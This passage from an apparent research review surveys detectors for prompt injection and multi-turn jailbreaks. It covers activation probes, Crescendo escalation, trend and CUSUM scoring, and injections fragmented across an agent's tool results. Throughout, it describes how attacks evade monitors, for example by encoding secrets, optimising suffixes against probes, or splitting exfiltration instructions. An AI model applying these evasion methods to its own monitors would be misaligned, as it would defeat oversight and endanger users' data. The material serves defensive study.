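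Even before this attack, Attention Tracker missed 69% of ordinary attacks on one of the two benchmarks, which uses multiple-choice exam questions. Its AUROC was 1.00 on both, meaning it ranked every attack above every clean text, so the misses came from a badly placed threshold. PromptGuard, a text classifier that Jia and colleagues tested for comparison, flagged 89% of the clean texts on the other benchmark, despite an AUROC of 0.92 there.

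### Predicting whether the model will obey

A probe can also look for signs that the model is going to follow an injection. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* investigated the best place to detect them in Qwen3-4B. The researchers took runs in which the model obeyed an attack and replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This rarely changed the outcome up to layer 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases.

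Detectors also worked better at layer 24 than at the two other layers they compared. When attacks replaced some letters with digits, a classifier at the first layer detected 13% of them, while one at layer 24 detected them all. But the layer-24 probe was less resistant to optimised disguises. It is the probe whose detection rate fell from 100% to 48% under a white-box attack that still got the model to comply.

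*BASIS* uses separate probes for the presence of an injection and its effect. A model has hundreds of attention heads, which are units that each distribute attention in their own way. For each head, BASIS computes the ratio

ρ = attention to the instructions / (attention to the instructions + attention to the data),

just before the model starts to answer. From these ratios, an existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection, and a breach probe estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

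This rule exists because many injections fail even without a detector. With the simplest set of developer instructions, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections in a sentiment-analysis task. BASIS blocked only 12% of those 322, while the other detectors in the comparison blocked at least 89%. The drawback was that 1.6% of the 500 attacks got past BASIS and worked.

Requiring both probes to agree also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering either estimate. The researchers tested this with GCG and AutoDAN, optimising each attack to make the injection succeed while lowering one of the two estimates. Three of the four combinations of attack method and probe produced no working attack that got past BASIS. When GCG targeted the breach probe, 12 of 50 attacks (24%) got past BASIS and worked, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks under the same instructions.

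Most of that fortyfold increase came from making the injections more effective. Without a detector, the optimised attacks worked 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary ones, a ninefold increase. The share of working attacks that BASIS missed rose about four and a half times, from 6% to 27%, so BASIS still stopped most of them. The experiment used one model, one task and one set of instructions.

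### MIRAGE

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct argument that attackers must give something up to evade detection. Its monitor is designed to detect only one thing that an injection may ask an agent to do, which is to disguise a secret and include it in a reply. The disguise might be Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, or a text whose initial letters spell out the secret. A probe scores the activations at each token the model generates and raises an alarm if the average score over five consecutive tokens reaches a threshold. If the model has to perform the encoding, the attack requires the computation that the probe detects.

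The researchers wrote 24 kinds of prompt to get around the monitor and tried each with five sets of credentials on Qwen2.5-7B, making 120 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the correctly encoded secret appeared in the reply and the monitor's score stayed below the threshold. None succeeded at the default threshold of 0.307, and three did at 0.405. The paper calls 0.405 "stricter", but a higher threshold makes evasion easier. All three successes used URL encoding on credentials that this encoding leaves unchanged, so the model had no encoding to do.

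The result of 0 in 120 is less impressive than it looks, because only six attempts produced a correctly encoded secret. The monitor caught all six at the default threshold and three at the higher one. A monitor that misses 39% of working attacks would still catch all six about one time in twenty. Another 71 attempts raised no alarm, but none leaked a correctly encoded secret. Revankar and colleagues attribute the low number of working attacks mainly to the model's refusals. They repeated the test on a smaller model with weaker safety training, but only seven attempts worked there.

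They also ran a white-box attack, which pushed the scores below the threshold within 50 steps. None of the five encodings was recoverable, which they interpret as a consequence of evading the detector. But they report zero recoverable encodings throughout the search, so the lower scores may not have caused the failures. In a separate test, only 7% of the model's outputs contained a recoverable encoding when the attacker did not select among them. At that rate, five attempts would all fail about 70% of the time anyway.

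An attacker may also avoid the computation by having the agent send the secret to a code tool, which encodes it outside the model. In a test of 81 attacks on an agent, the probe caught 31, the model refused 27, and the other 23 got past the probe this way. Revankar and colleagues added a second probe that reads the activations just before the reply begins, and it caught 19 of the 23. The second probe was not tested against the 120 adaptive attempts.

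The monitor's performance also depends heavily on the model it runs on. On 46 harmless tasks involving encoding, such as explaining Base64, its false-positive rate was 0% with Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues describe the link between evasion and failure as a pattern observed within the limits of their tests and say it does not prove that evasion is impossible.

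### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies to show how evasion differs from attack success. For BASIS, it shows the most successful of the four attacks.

| Study | Detector | What the attacker did | Evaded the detector | Evaded it and worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahed and Alouani | Five layer probes | Optimised for evasion only | 94% and 99.6% | Not measured |
| Jia and colleagues | Attention Tracker | Optimised for both aims | 66% and 100% | 66% and 100% |
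| *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* | Probe at layer 24 | Optimised for both aims | 52% | Model still complied, no separate rate |
| *BASIS* | Existence and breach probes | Optimised for both aims | 30% | 24% |
| Revankar and colleagues | Encoding probe, default threshold | Wrote 24 kinds of prompt | 59% | 0% |

The highest evasion rates on large samples come from the only attack that did not account for whether the injection still worked. That probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Attention Tracker failed almost as badly against attacks whose injections still worked.

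Access to the model explains another part. Every attack in the table except the hand-written prompts used gradients from the model and the detector, which an attacker who can use the model only through a company's service doesn't have. None of the five studies tests an attacker who keeps rewriting an injection after learning only whether the probe blocked it, which would be the more realistic threat to such a service.

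If the model is public, keeping the probe secret may not help much. Revankar and colleagues retrained their probe from different random starting points and got nearly the same weights each time, with a cosine similarity above 0.998 (1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction). An attacker with the same model and similar training data could therefore probably build a close copy. Their finding concerns one kind of probe, and a defender could choose training data that is harder for an attacker to guess.

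The number and kind of attempts also matter. The hand-written prompts against MIRAGE didn't change in response to its scores, whereas the gradient attacks tested many candidates and kept the best. As with DataSentinel, the failure of 24 kinds of hand-written prompt doesn't rule out that another kind would succeed.

It should also matter whether a probe measures an injection's presence or its effect. In *BASIS*, the existence probe's score had an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting whether an injection would succeed, compared with 0.95 for the breach probe. A test set that mixes successful and failed attacks can hide this difference. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 60% of the attacks on Qwen failed, so an overall detection rate would mostly have measured performance on harmless failures.

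The only attack that got through in the BASIS results targeted the breach probe, which suggests that a probe for an injection's effect is easier to evade than one for its presence. One might expect the opposite, because an attacker can discard the signs of an injection but not its effect. But a breach probe learns activation patterns that accompanied success in its training data, and a new attack may succeed without them. Detecting a breach is also harder than detecting an injection. The existence probe separated clean and injected texts perfectly in the ordinary tests, so an attacker has to lower its score further to evade it.

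Predicting whether a model will obey an injection is even harder for agents. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* tested probes on two agent benchmarks. The probes detected the presence of an injection perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but their best AUROC for predicting obedience was 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54, close to chance, on the other. The researchers suggest that an agent's decision forms over several generated steps, so the activations at a single token reveal little about it.

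### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Voting among probes on the same model gave little protection, but a different kind of detector may do better. The suffix that halved the layer-24 probe's detection rate lowered the rate of Protect AI's text classifier only from 62.5% to 60%. Those two rates and the probe's unrounded 47.5% are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have included as few as 40 attacks. With 40 attacks, the suffix would have caused the classifier to detect just one fewer.

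If the two detectors' misses were independent, about 21% of the attacks with the suffix would get past both (0.525 × 0.40). This estimate assumes that the attacker optimises only against the probe. The objective Jia and colleagues used could also include a term for the text classifier, but none of these studies measured how much that would reduce the attack's success. Using both detectors would also combine their false alarms, which could affect as much as 10% of harmless inputs at these thresholds.

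A windowed perplexity filter may also catch a GCG suffix that hides an injection from a probe. An attacker could switch to a more fluent method such as AutoDAN, but in the BASIS tests, no working AutoDAN attack got past the probes, even though the attacks made the model obey at least 98% of the time.

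## Gradual escalation over the turns of a conversation

The detectors described so far mostly judge one text at a time. In a conversation, an attacker can therefore approach a harmful request in small steps, with each message scoring below the threshold. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. A turn, t, is a user's message together with the model's reply. The conversation as a whole is harmful, but a detector g that scores each turn alone never reaches its threshold τ:

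max g(tᵢ) < τ.

A detector G that also considers the earlier turns does reach its own threshold θ:

max G(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

For example, someone might ask where a person works, later ask when the office closes, and later still ask which train line serves the area. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they could help a stalker.

### Crescendo

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed at Microsoft and described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a general question about a subject and then asks the model to expand on parts of its own replies, moving a little closer to the goal each time. If the model refuses, the attacker withdraws the message and tries another wording. The attack needs only ordinary access to a chat service.

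The user's messages can stay harmless because the model supplies the harmful content. Russinovich and colleagues measured this with a mild example, trying to get LLaMA-2 70B to use a swear word. After two questions about the history of swearing, the model was almost certain to agree to write a paragraph "using it". The chance of agreement fell below 1% when the last message named the word, which also gave a detector more to find.

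Crescendo and most other attacks in the research on conversations are jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, found no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections. The results below may not carry over to indirect injection, because an attacker who plants a document usually sees no replies to build on. However, weak instructions can also add up over an agent's tool calls.

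### Adding up suspicious phrases

Corll's formula is for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide quickly, without calling a model of its own. The proxy searches each message for phrases in several categories, such as claims of special authority or attempts to give the model a new role. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

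An obvious way to score the conversation is to average these scores, perhaps giving later messages more weight. But if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and still 0.5 after twenty, so persistence adds nothing. Corll instead uses

score = peak + 0.45 × m + 0.15 × (c − 1) + bonuses,

with the total capped at 1. The peak is the highest score of any message, m is the share of messages with a match, and c is the number of different categories matched. One bonus adds 0.2 if the scores have risen over at least the last three messages. Another adds 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same text. The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

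Suppose a user sends four messages. The first and third match nothing, the second claims that an administrator has approved an exception and scores 0.3, and the fourth tells the model to take on an unrestricted role and scores 0.5. The total starts from the peak score of 0.5. It gains 0.225 because half the messages match and 0.15 for matching a second category. Neither bonus applies, so the total is 0.875 and the proxy blocks the request. An average that favours later messages would be only about 0.23.

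The test used 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The formula detected 90.8% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Corll reports tuning the settings on separate data, but gives the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations for the tuning experiment as for the final test, and the same result at the chosen setting. It is therefore unclear how separate the two sets were.

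The attacks were also artificial and less varied than real ones would be. Corll assembled 579 of them from sentences in a collection of single-message jailbreaks, and many ended up with identical scores. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77% to 90% because a group of attacks went from 0.675 to exactly 0.7.

Harmless messages lower the score by reducing m. If every message matches a single category with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.75, but if only three out of four do, it is 0.64 and the conversation passes. Of the 54 attacks the formula missed, 15 opened with harmless messages that lowered the score this way. The formula and its phrase list are public, so an attacker could calculate the score of a planned conversation. Corll did not test such an attacker.

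The formula also detected none of the Crescendo-style conversations that Corll tried, and the results above exclude them. Corll explains that these attacks use deliberately innocent wording, which a search for suspicious phrases cannot recognise. If every message scores zero, adding up the scores over a conversation does not help, and neither does the bonus for rising scores, which Corll describes as capturing the Crescendo pattern.

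### The trend of the scores and their level

A classifier that responds to meaning should find more evidence than a list of phrases would. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a gateway that scores every request to a language model and sends suspicious ones to a decoy model, where the operator can study the attacker. Small classifiers estimate the risk in seven areas, such as jailbreaks and malicious code. The gateway divides each estimate by the threshold for that area, takes the highest result as the request's score, and diverts the request if the score is 1 or more.

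To test gradual escalation, Jin had a language model write 14 attack conversations and 30 harmless ones. Each attack had three to five messages, starting innocently and ending with a harmful request. The attacks' average score rose from 0.94 at the first message to 1.51 at the fifth. Scores for the harmless conversations stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, just below the threshold.

Jin compared rules based on the level of the scores with rules based on their trend, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores m₁, m₂ and so on:

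slope = Σ(t − t̄)(mₜ − m̄) / Σ(t − t̄)².

Here t is the message number, and t̄ and m̄ are averages. The average attack scores have a slope of about 0.14 per message. The trend rules require a slope of at least 0.05 and a high final score.

| Rule | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Level: any message scores at least 1 | 14 of 14 | 73% |
| Level: accumulated suspicion | Not reported | 97% |
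| Trend: rising scores, last one at least 1.1 | 14 of 14 | 6.7% |
| Trend: rising scores, last one at least 1.25 | 14 of 14 | 0% |

The 73% and 97% are false-positive rates, not detection rates. The simple level rule caught every attack too, but it would have been unusable because it flagged most harmless conversations. Jin concludes that the trend, not the accumulated level, separates attacks from harmless conversations.

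This comparison favours the trend rules, because Jin chose their thresholds on the same 44 conversations and left the level rule at its original setting. The strictest trend rule caught all 14 attacks, so each must have ended with a score of at least 1.25, and a plain threshold of 1.25 would have caught them all too. Jin doesn't report how many harmless conversations that threshold would have flagged, but a later experiment suggests that a better threshold avoids many of the false positives. On 20 new attacks and 20 new harmless conversations, raising the plain threshold from 1 to 1.2 cut the false-positive rate from 65% to 15% without missing any more attacks.

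Jin then tested the recalibrated level rule and the trend rule together on 35 attacks and 25 harmless conversations that were not used to set the thresholds. The rules caught all 35 attacks and flagged 2 of the harmless conversations (8%). With so few harmless conversations, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The alarm came at message 2.8 on average. Some alarms must have come at the first or second message, before a trend could be measured, so the level rule probably accounts for part of this result.

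The trend rule may still be useful. A version that used only the messages received so far caught all 14 original attacks and flagged one of the 30 harmless conversations. In six of the attacks, it raised the alarm before the final harmful request. But the comparison was between a tuned trend rule and a badly set level rule on a small set of generated conversations, so it doesn't show that trend rules are generally better than level rules.

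### Attackers who vary their pace

An attacker who knows about the trend rule might try to keep the scores from rising steadily. Jin told the language model that wrote the scripts about the defence and instructed it to escalate very slowly, to alternate between advancing and retreating, or to pause for harmless messages on other subjects. HoneyRoute caught all nine of the first such attacks. In a larger test at the recalibrated setting, it caught 42 of 43:

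| Pacing | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Creeping forward | 12 of 13 |
| Advancing and retreating | 15 of 15 |
| Pausing | 15 of 15 |

Changing the pace of escalation didn't help much because the classifiers responded to the content of the messages. In the first nine attacks, the last message scored between 1.38 and 1.48 on average, high enough to trigger an alarm even without a rising trend. In the one missed attack, the harmful request never scored above the threshold. Jin describes an attack that never escalates as the only viable evasion, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a single miss.

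The attacker in this test was also weak. The language model had instructions to evade the gateway but no scores to learn from, and Jin acknowledges that it did not formally optimise its attacks against the rule. The study does not cover attackers who can access the classifier's gradients or estimate the threshold through repeated queries. The results therefore suggest that the rule can withstand simple changes of pace, but they provide little evidence about boundary probing.

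Jin tested an attacker who could see the scores, but only on single requests. In each of four rounds, the attacker wrote five paraphrases and kept the one with the lowest score. Only 1 of 40 attacks got below the threshold. That is encouraging, but 20 paraphrases is a short search. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker far more attempts and allowed new pretexts.

Jin measured whether the gateway flagged the scripts, not whether a target model would have complied with them. The language model also wrote each script in advance and ended it with a harmful request, while a real Crescendo attacker responds to the target model's replies and may never state the request openly.

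### Conversations with no openly harmful message

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the detector GradSafe on Crescendo attacks that had succeeded. GradSafe pairs a user's message with an agreeable reply ("Sure") and calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Its score measures how closely this change resembles the typical change for openly harmful requests. They applied GradSafe to single messages, groups of consecutive messages and the user's side of whole conversations.

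GradSafe was moderately good at distinguishing 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from 2,000 real WildChat conversations. Its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.81 when it scored each message separately and took the highest score. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. With groups of three messages, this fell to 0.31, so the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 ranked the Crescendo attacks lower still, with an AUROC of 0.14 to 0.19, when it was given only the user's messages, although its makers designed it to process the replies as well.

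Sheta and colleagues found that Crescendo messages were neutral and formally worded, while real harmless conversations often contained emotional or provocative language. Even without being adapted to GradSafe, ordinary Crescendo has some of the effect of entropy mimicry, because it hides the attack in messages that look more harmless than the average harmless message.

Including more of the conversation made detection worse on Llama. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the evidence in the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the whole conversation worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59. The benefit of adding context therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the method.

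HoneyRoute's classifiers work differently, so these findings don't show that it would miss the same attacks. Jin replayed four human-written Crescendo conversations, and the gateway flagged all four at the first message. But the threshold at the time was 1, at which the gateway also flagged 73% of harmless conversations. The four opening messages scored 1.15 to 1.40, so at the recalibrated threshold of 1.2 the gateway would have missed at least one of them.

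### A judge that remembers earlier turns

If the harmful content appears mainly in the model's replies, a detector has to read those too. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model as a judge in three roles. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5, another looks for escalation in the conversation so far, and a third checks whether the previous reply could help someone cause harm. THRD combines the results as

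F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω,

where R is the rating of the current message and Ω combines the warnings about the history and the previous reply. If R is 1, the history counts in full, and if R is 5, it doesn't count at all because the message is bad enough on its own. THRD adds a penalty if the total has not fallen over three consecutive turns. A moderate total makes the model answer more cautiously, while a high total makes it refuse that message and every later one.

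Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against two automated attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. THRD reduced attack success rates from 73–100% without a defence to 0.2–4.0%. In more than 70% of X-Teaming attacks, THRD first refused at the second turn or later, so the opening message often gave too little evidence to justify refusing.

The experiments also help to separate the effect of seeing earlier turns from the effect of seeing them in order. Removing the prompt that examines the history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1.6% to 26%, and removing the check on replies raised it to 17%. Shuffling the earlier turns made much less difference in a test with Tempest, where attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that order matters, but the change is small, which suggests that the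 content of the history matters more.

X-Teaming and Tempest respond to the target model's replies, including its refusals, so the test was partly adaptive. But neither attack was designed to exploit THRD's prompts or scoring formula. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack optimised against the prompts or formula could be more successful, as could one that spreads its intent over a much longer conversation. The judge reads text written by the attacker, so the attacker may also be able to manipulate it with instructions, as DataFlip did to DataSentinel's detection model.

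Checking each message takes 15 to 22 seconds on the researchers' hardware, which is slow for a chat service. Permanent refusal reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 5.2% to 1.6%, but after a false alarm the user has to start a new conversation.

### Harmless conversations about sensitive subjects

Ma and colleagues measured excessive refusals on individual prompts. The rate rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%, but these figures don't measure the effect on long conversations. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each message, and one refusal ends the conversation, about 26% of harmless conversations with 30 messages will end early.

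Harmless conversations can also escalate. A nurse might ask what a drug treats, then about its side effects, and then how much of it is dangerous. A trend rule could flag these legitimate questions. Jin's harmless conversations had almost no upward trend, so they can't be used to estimate how often such false alarms would happen.

Mishra and colleagues made the comparison harder by pairing attacks with harmless conversations of the same length on the same subjects. They combined three signals: movement away from the original topic, the build-up of sensitive information, and a growing willingness to comply. A simple weighted sum of these signals, with the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, also flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole transcript, separated the two groups perfectly. This supports using a judge with memory, but the conversations all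 came from templates, which may have made the task easier.

A detector's apparent performance can depend heavily on which harmless conversations are used to test it. Sheta and colleagues set a GradSafe threshold using 183 polished conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, GradSafe flagged 9% of those conversations and 91% of the harmless real ones from WildChat. Jin's false-positive rates of 0% to 8% also come from generated conversations and could rise just as sharply with real users.

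To reduce such mistakes, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to consider both a harmless and a malicious explanation of the conversation before it answers fully, answers with limits, or refuses. The training data include 600 harmless conversations that gradually approach a sensitive question, a pattern that a trend rule might mistake for an attack. Over seven kinds of multi-turn attack, TRACE reduced the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model still complied with 93.3% of harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal.

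### Starting a new session

An attacker can also split the task between separate conversations. A detector that starts each conversation with a clean record cannot use evidence from earlier ones, and even THRD's permanent refusal applies only to the current conversation. Damianakis and Psounis call these session-splitting attacks and conclude that reliable detection requires linking the sessions.

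*Magnet* (2026) proposes keeping a record of what each user has obtained across sessions. An expert lists the components of an attack, and the system marks which ones appear in each session. If a user gets the first of five components in one session and the third and fourth in another, the combined record shows three out of five. Components can be harmless separately but useful together, such as a login form and code for sending email, which can be combined for phishing. This method doesn't depend on the order or pace in which the user obtains the components, but it can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down.

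A detector that looks across sessions also has to search through far more harmless material. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes 109 attack messages from 26 attack scenarios in a set of about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no part of an attack. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those harmless sessions would raise about 10 false alarms, and attacks would be much rarer in most real traffic.

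If the attacker also changes accounts, the defender has to recognise them by what they write. In Jin's test with disguised versions of known attacks, HoneyRoute matched a request to the correct one of 30 attack campaigns 57% of the time, and to the correct one of 150 campaigns 25% of the time. Both figures are far above chance and could help an analyst who reviews a list of suspects. Automatically linking pairs of requests from the same campaign was much less reliable. Only about 10% of the links were correct, partly because many campaigns were very similar. The test contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how often such a system would link a harmless user to someone else's earlier messages.

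## Weak instructions spread over an agent's run

An agent may read dozens of web pages, files and tool results while it carries out one request. An attacker who controls some of that text can divide an instruction among several places. For example, one file might contain an instruction to back up the work when it is finished, a later one might give an address for backups, and a third might list the configuration files to include. Each instruction could look ordinary on its own, but an agent that follows all three sends private files to the attacker.

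Agents can act on instructions that arrive in pieces. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split forbidden actions into two incomplete fragments and hid them in long retrieved texts, with a cue telling the agent to combine them. An automated search revised the wording based on what the agent did. Across seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction in one piece. Some of the difference may come from the padding, which only the fragmented attack had. The attack could also succeed when the fragments arrived in separate tool results. The cue is itself an instruction, and these figures don't show whether a detector would have flagged it.

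*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, June 2026) tests whether a monitor can detect an attack divided across several events by adding up their scores, when each score alone is too low to raise an alarm. An event is any piece of text the monitor sees, such as a user's message or a tool result. Corll also devised the phrase-scoring formula for conversations.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the attacker's reach

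Corll inserted attack instructions into records of harmless runs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks. An automated generator revised each insertion until a language model used as a judge scored it below the threshold. Corll then scored the insertions with a different kind of detector, whose scores the generator did not receive. This detector uses the higher of two scores, one from a classifier based on short sequences of characters and one from a classifier that compares a text's meaning with known attacks.

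If the generator could query the second detector, the experiment would be circular. The generator would revise each insertion until it scored below the threshold, so the procedure itself would ensure that no single event raised an alarm. It could also aim for scores just below the threshold, which would guarantee that the sum rises. With two unrelated detectors, an insertion that scores low on the first may still score high on the second. In the main test, only one of 24 insertions scored above the second detector's threshold.

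Nasr and colleagues let attackers see the detectors' scores, but this didn't make their tests circular, because the aim was to find out whether any attack could get through. Corll asks whether quiet instructions leave a trace that a sum can detect when nobody has designed them to. Corll's design suits that question, but it can't show how well the sum would work against an attacker who knows about it.

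A generator could also get low scores by writing text that contains no instruction. To prevent this, a separate language model checked that each insertion contained a real instruction tied to an action the agent took in the recorded run. Because any added text can raise the sum, Corll also put the same number of harmless insertions into similar runs for comparison. The experiment does not measure attack success, since the instructions were added to records of finished runs.

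### The arithmetic of the sum

The monitor applies the same CUSUM as CPD Online, but to event scores instead of token entropies. Each event changes the sum by s − k, where s is its score and k is a reference value, and the sum never falls below zero. Corll set k to the median score of harmless events, which was 0.4295 in the main test, and recorded the highest value the sum reached in each run. The threshold for a single event was 0.50, so none of the events in these examples would raise an alarm:

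| Scores of successive events | Highest value of the sum |
|---|---|
| Four at 0.48 | 0.202 |
| Four at 0.48, with one at 0.41 between each pair | 0.144 |
| Four at 0.48, with one at 0.35 between each pair | 0.051 |
| Any number at 0.41 | 0 |

An event at 0.48 adds 0.0505 to the sum, so four in a row add about 0.20. An event at 0.41 leaves a sum of zero unchanged and subtracts 0.0195 from a sum that is already above zero. An event at 0.35 subtracts 0.0795, which is enough to cancel a preceding event at 0.48, so four attack events separated by events at 0.35 raise the sum no higher than one would.

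An event that stays under the threshold can add at most 0.0705 to the sum. The sum therefore works only on scores between about 0.43 and 0.50, and an attacker can avoid it by writing quieter instructions or placing them further apart. Small differences in the scores changed the results considerably. In an earlier run, insertions scored 0.41 to 0.46 against a reference value of 0.451, and the sum's AUROC was 0.463, slightly worse than chance. In another run, insertions at 0.47 to 0.49 gave an AUROC of 0.75. Corll then aimed for 0.46 to 0.50 so that the insertions would register, but an attacker who knew about the sum would aim lower.

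The sum also builds up during harmless runs. Because k is the median, about half of all harmless events score above it, and a long run is more likely to contain several of them in a row. A working monitor would need an alarm level that allows for this. *Amplify, Don't Create* doesn't set one or report a false-positive rate, and describes its result as a study of a mechanism, not a deployable detector.

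### Concentrated attacks

The first test used 40 harmless runs and nine attacks that did little to spread their signal. The detector had an AUROC of 0.766 when scoring single events. Summing the scores over each run raised it to 0.858, a gain of 0.092 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155).

Most of the gain did not require summing event scores. The highest event score in each run gave an AUROC of 0.828, and the remaining difference of 0.031 could easily be chance (interval −0.033 to 0.100). Corll expected this result because one high-scoring event is enough to expose a concentrated attack.

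Run length may also explain some of the gain, as text length may have for CPD Online. The test had 33 attack events in 9 runs and 83 harmless events, so the attack runs averaged at least 3.7 events and the harmless runs at most 2.1.

### Repository theft

The main test used GitHub tasks in which the agent repeatedly copies, creates or uploads code repositories. Corll inserted four quiet instructions into each attack run, directing the agent to send code to the attacker. Two of the six attack runs were excluded, one because an insertion scored above the threshold and the other because it failed the check for a real instruction, leaving four to compare with six controls.

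The attack runs tended to have higher summed scores than the controls even before anything was inserted (AUROC 0.750). Corll therefore subtracted each run's original sum and compared only the increases. Their AUROC was 0.708, equivalent to the attack having the larger increase in 17 of the 24 possible pairs. The same comparison for the highest event score gave 0.417, so the attacks had not simply added one conspicuous event. The difference between these two results is the paper's main evidence that the signal accumulated.

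Much of the positive result depends on one attack run, which increased the sum by 0.143. It is the clearest case of accumulation, because its highest event score rose by only 0.011. The other three attacks increased the sum by 0.051, 0.033 and 0.008. Two of the controls increased it more, by 0.060 and 0.055. In the attack with the 0.051 increase, the highest event score apparently rose by the same amount, which suggests that a single insertion was responsible.

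Subtracting the original sum may not remove the initial difference between the runs either. If the events around an insertion already score above k, the insertion adds to a sum that is already rising. In a lower-scoring run, the sum starts from zero at the same insertion, and if it never exceeds the run's old maximum, no increase is recorded. Attack runs that started out with higher scores could have had larger increases for this reason alone.

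### Broader actions

Corll repeated the test on file and download tasks and added a shopping scenario. Three attacks remained after the checks, and none of them increased the sum. The harmless insertions used as controls often did, and the AUROC of 0.167 means that they usually had the larger increase. The detector gave almost every action, harmless or malicious, a score of about 0.42.

Corll also tried reference values from 0.25 to 0.50, but the attacks did not accumulate more than the controls at any useful setting. At 0.25, the AUROC of the whole sums, without subtraction, reached 0.889. But nearly every event adds to the sum at that setting, so the sum mostly reflected how long a run was and how high its events had scored before the insertions, and a monitor tuned this way would flag long GitHub tasks.

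### Repeated runs of one task

The four attacks in the repository test came from only three tasks. The benchmark has four tasks suited to stealing a repository, but one of them has too few suitable actions for four insertions. Corll argues that the twelve attack runs from testing four models on these three tasks would not be twelve independent pieces of evidence.

Runs of the same task share features such as the order of steps, the places where an instruction can go, and the scores of ordinary events. If one task contains high-scoring events, the sum will probably climb in all four of its runs. Treating these runs as independent samples is called pseudo-replication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984 for a common mistake in field experiments. It is like measuring four leaves on each of three plants and reporting a sample of twelve plants.

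A standard correction shows how much the repetition can matter. If there are m runs per task and the results of runs on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 12, m = 4 and a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, this comes to about 3.5. If the correlation were zero, all twelve would count.

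Three tasks can't support a strong conclusion even if the data look good. The best possible result is for all three attack averages to rank above all six controls. That would happen by chance once in 84 times, or 1.2%, because there are 84 ways to choose which three of nine values belong to attacks. Corll projected an AUROC of about 0.78 for a larger study of the same tasks, which corresponds to ranking 14 of the 18 attack-control pairs correctly. A result at least that good would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

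More convincing evidence would require new tasks, but Corll found no existing benchmark that could supply them. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The study has a single author, and its public release omits the inserted texts, so the scores are hard for others to check.

### Why a sum can't create a signal

The failure on broader actions is more informative than the weak success on repository theft, because simple arithmetic explains it. Suppose attack events score higher than harmless ones by m on average, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. If the scores are independent, a plain sum over n events separates the two by nm, while its random variation grows only as √n σ. The separation relative to the noise is

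√n × m / σ.

With m = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, this ratio is 0.4 for one event and 2 for 25 events, so a difference that is nearly invisible in one event becomes fairly clear in 25. If m is zero, the ratio is zero for any number of events. A CUSUM is more complicated because it resets, but it has the same limitation. This is why Corll calls accumulation an amplifier.

Detectors often produce little signal to amplify when they score the text that agents read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested detectors on real tool output. At their default thresholds, they flagged about a fifth of harmless outputs, and with thresholds high enough to make false alarms rare, they missed almost every injection. PIGuard scored a message confirming a password change at 1.00. That one harmless event would add 0.57 to a CUSUM with a reference value of 0.4295, nearly three times the combined contribution of four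 attack events scoring 0.48 each.

A sum can still be useful for deciding when to look more closely. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting gradual jailbreaks, runs a CUSUM over the turns of a conversation and starts a check that takes more compute when the sum is high but below the alarm level. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea against people who split a cyberattack among several accounts. Its monitor groups related requests from different users, adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group, and has a language model review the group if the total is large enough.

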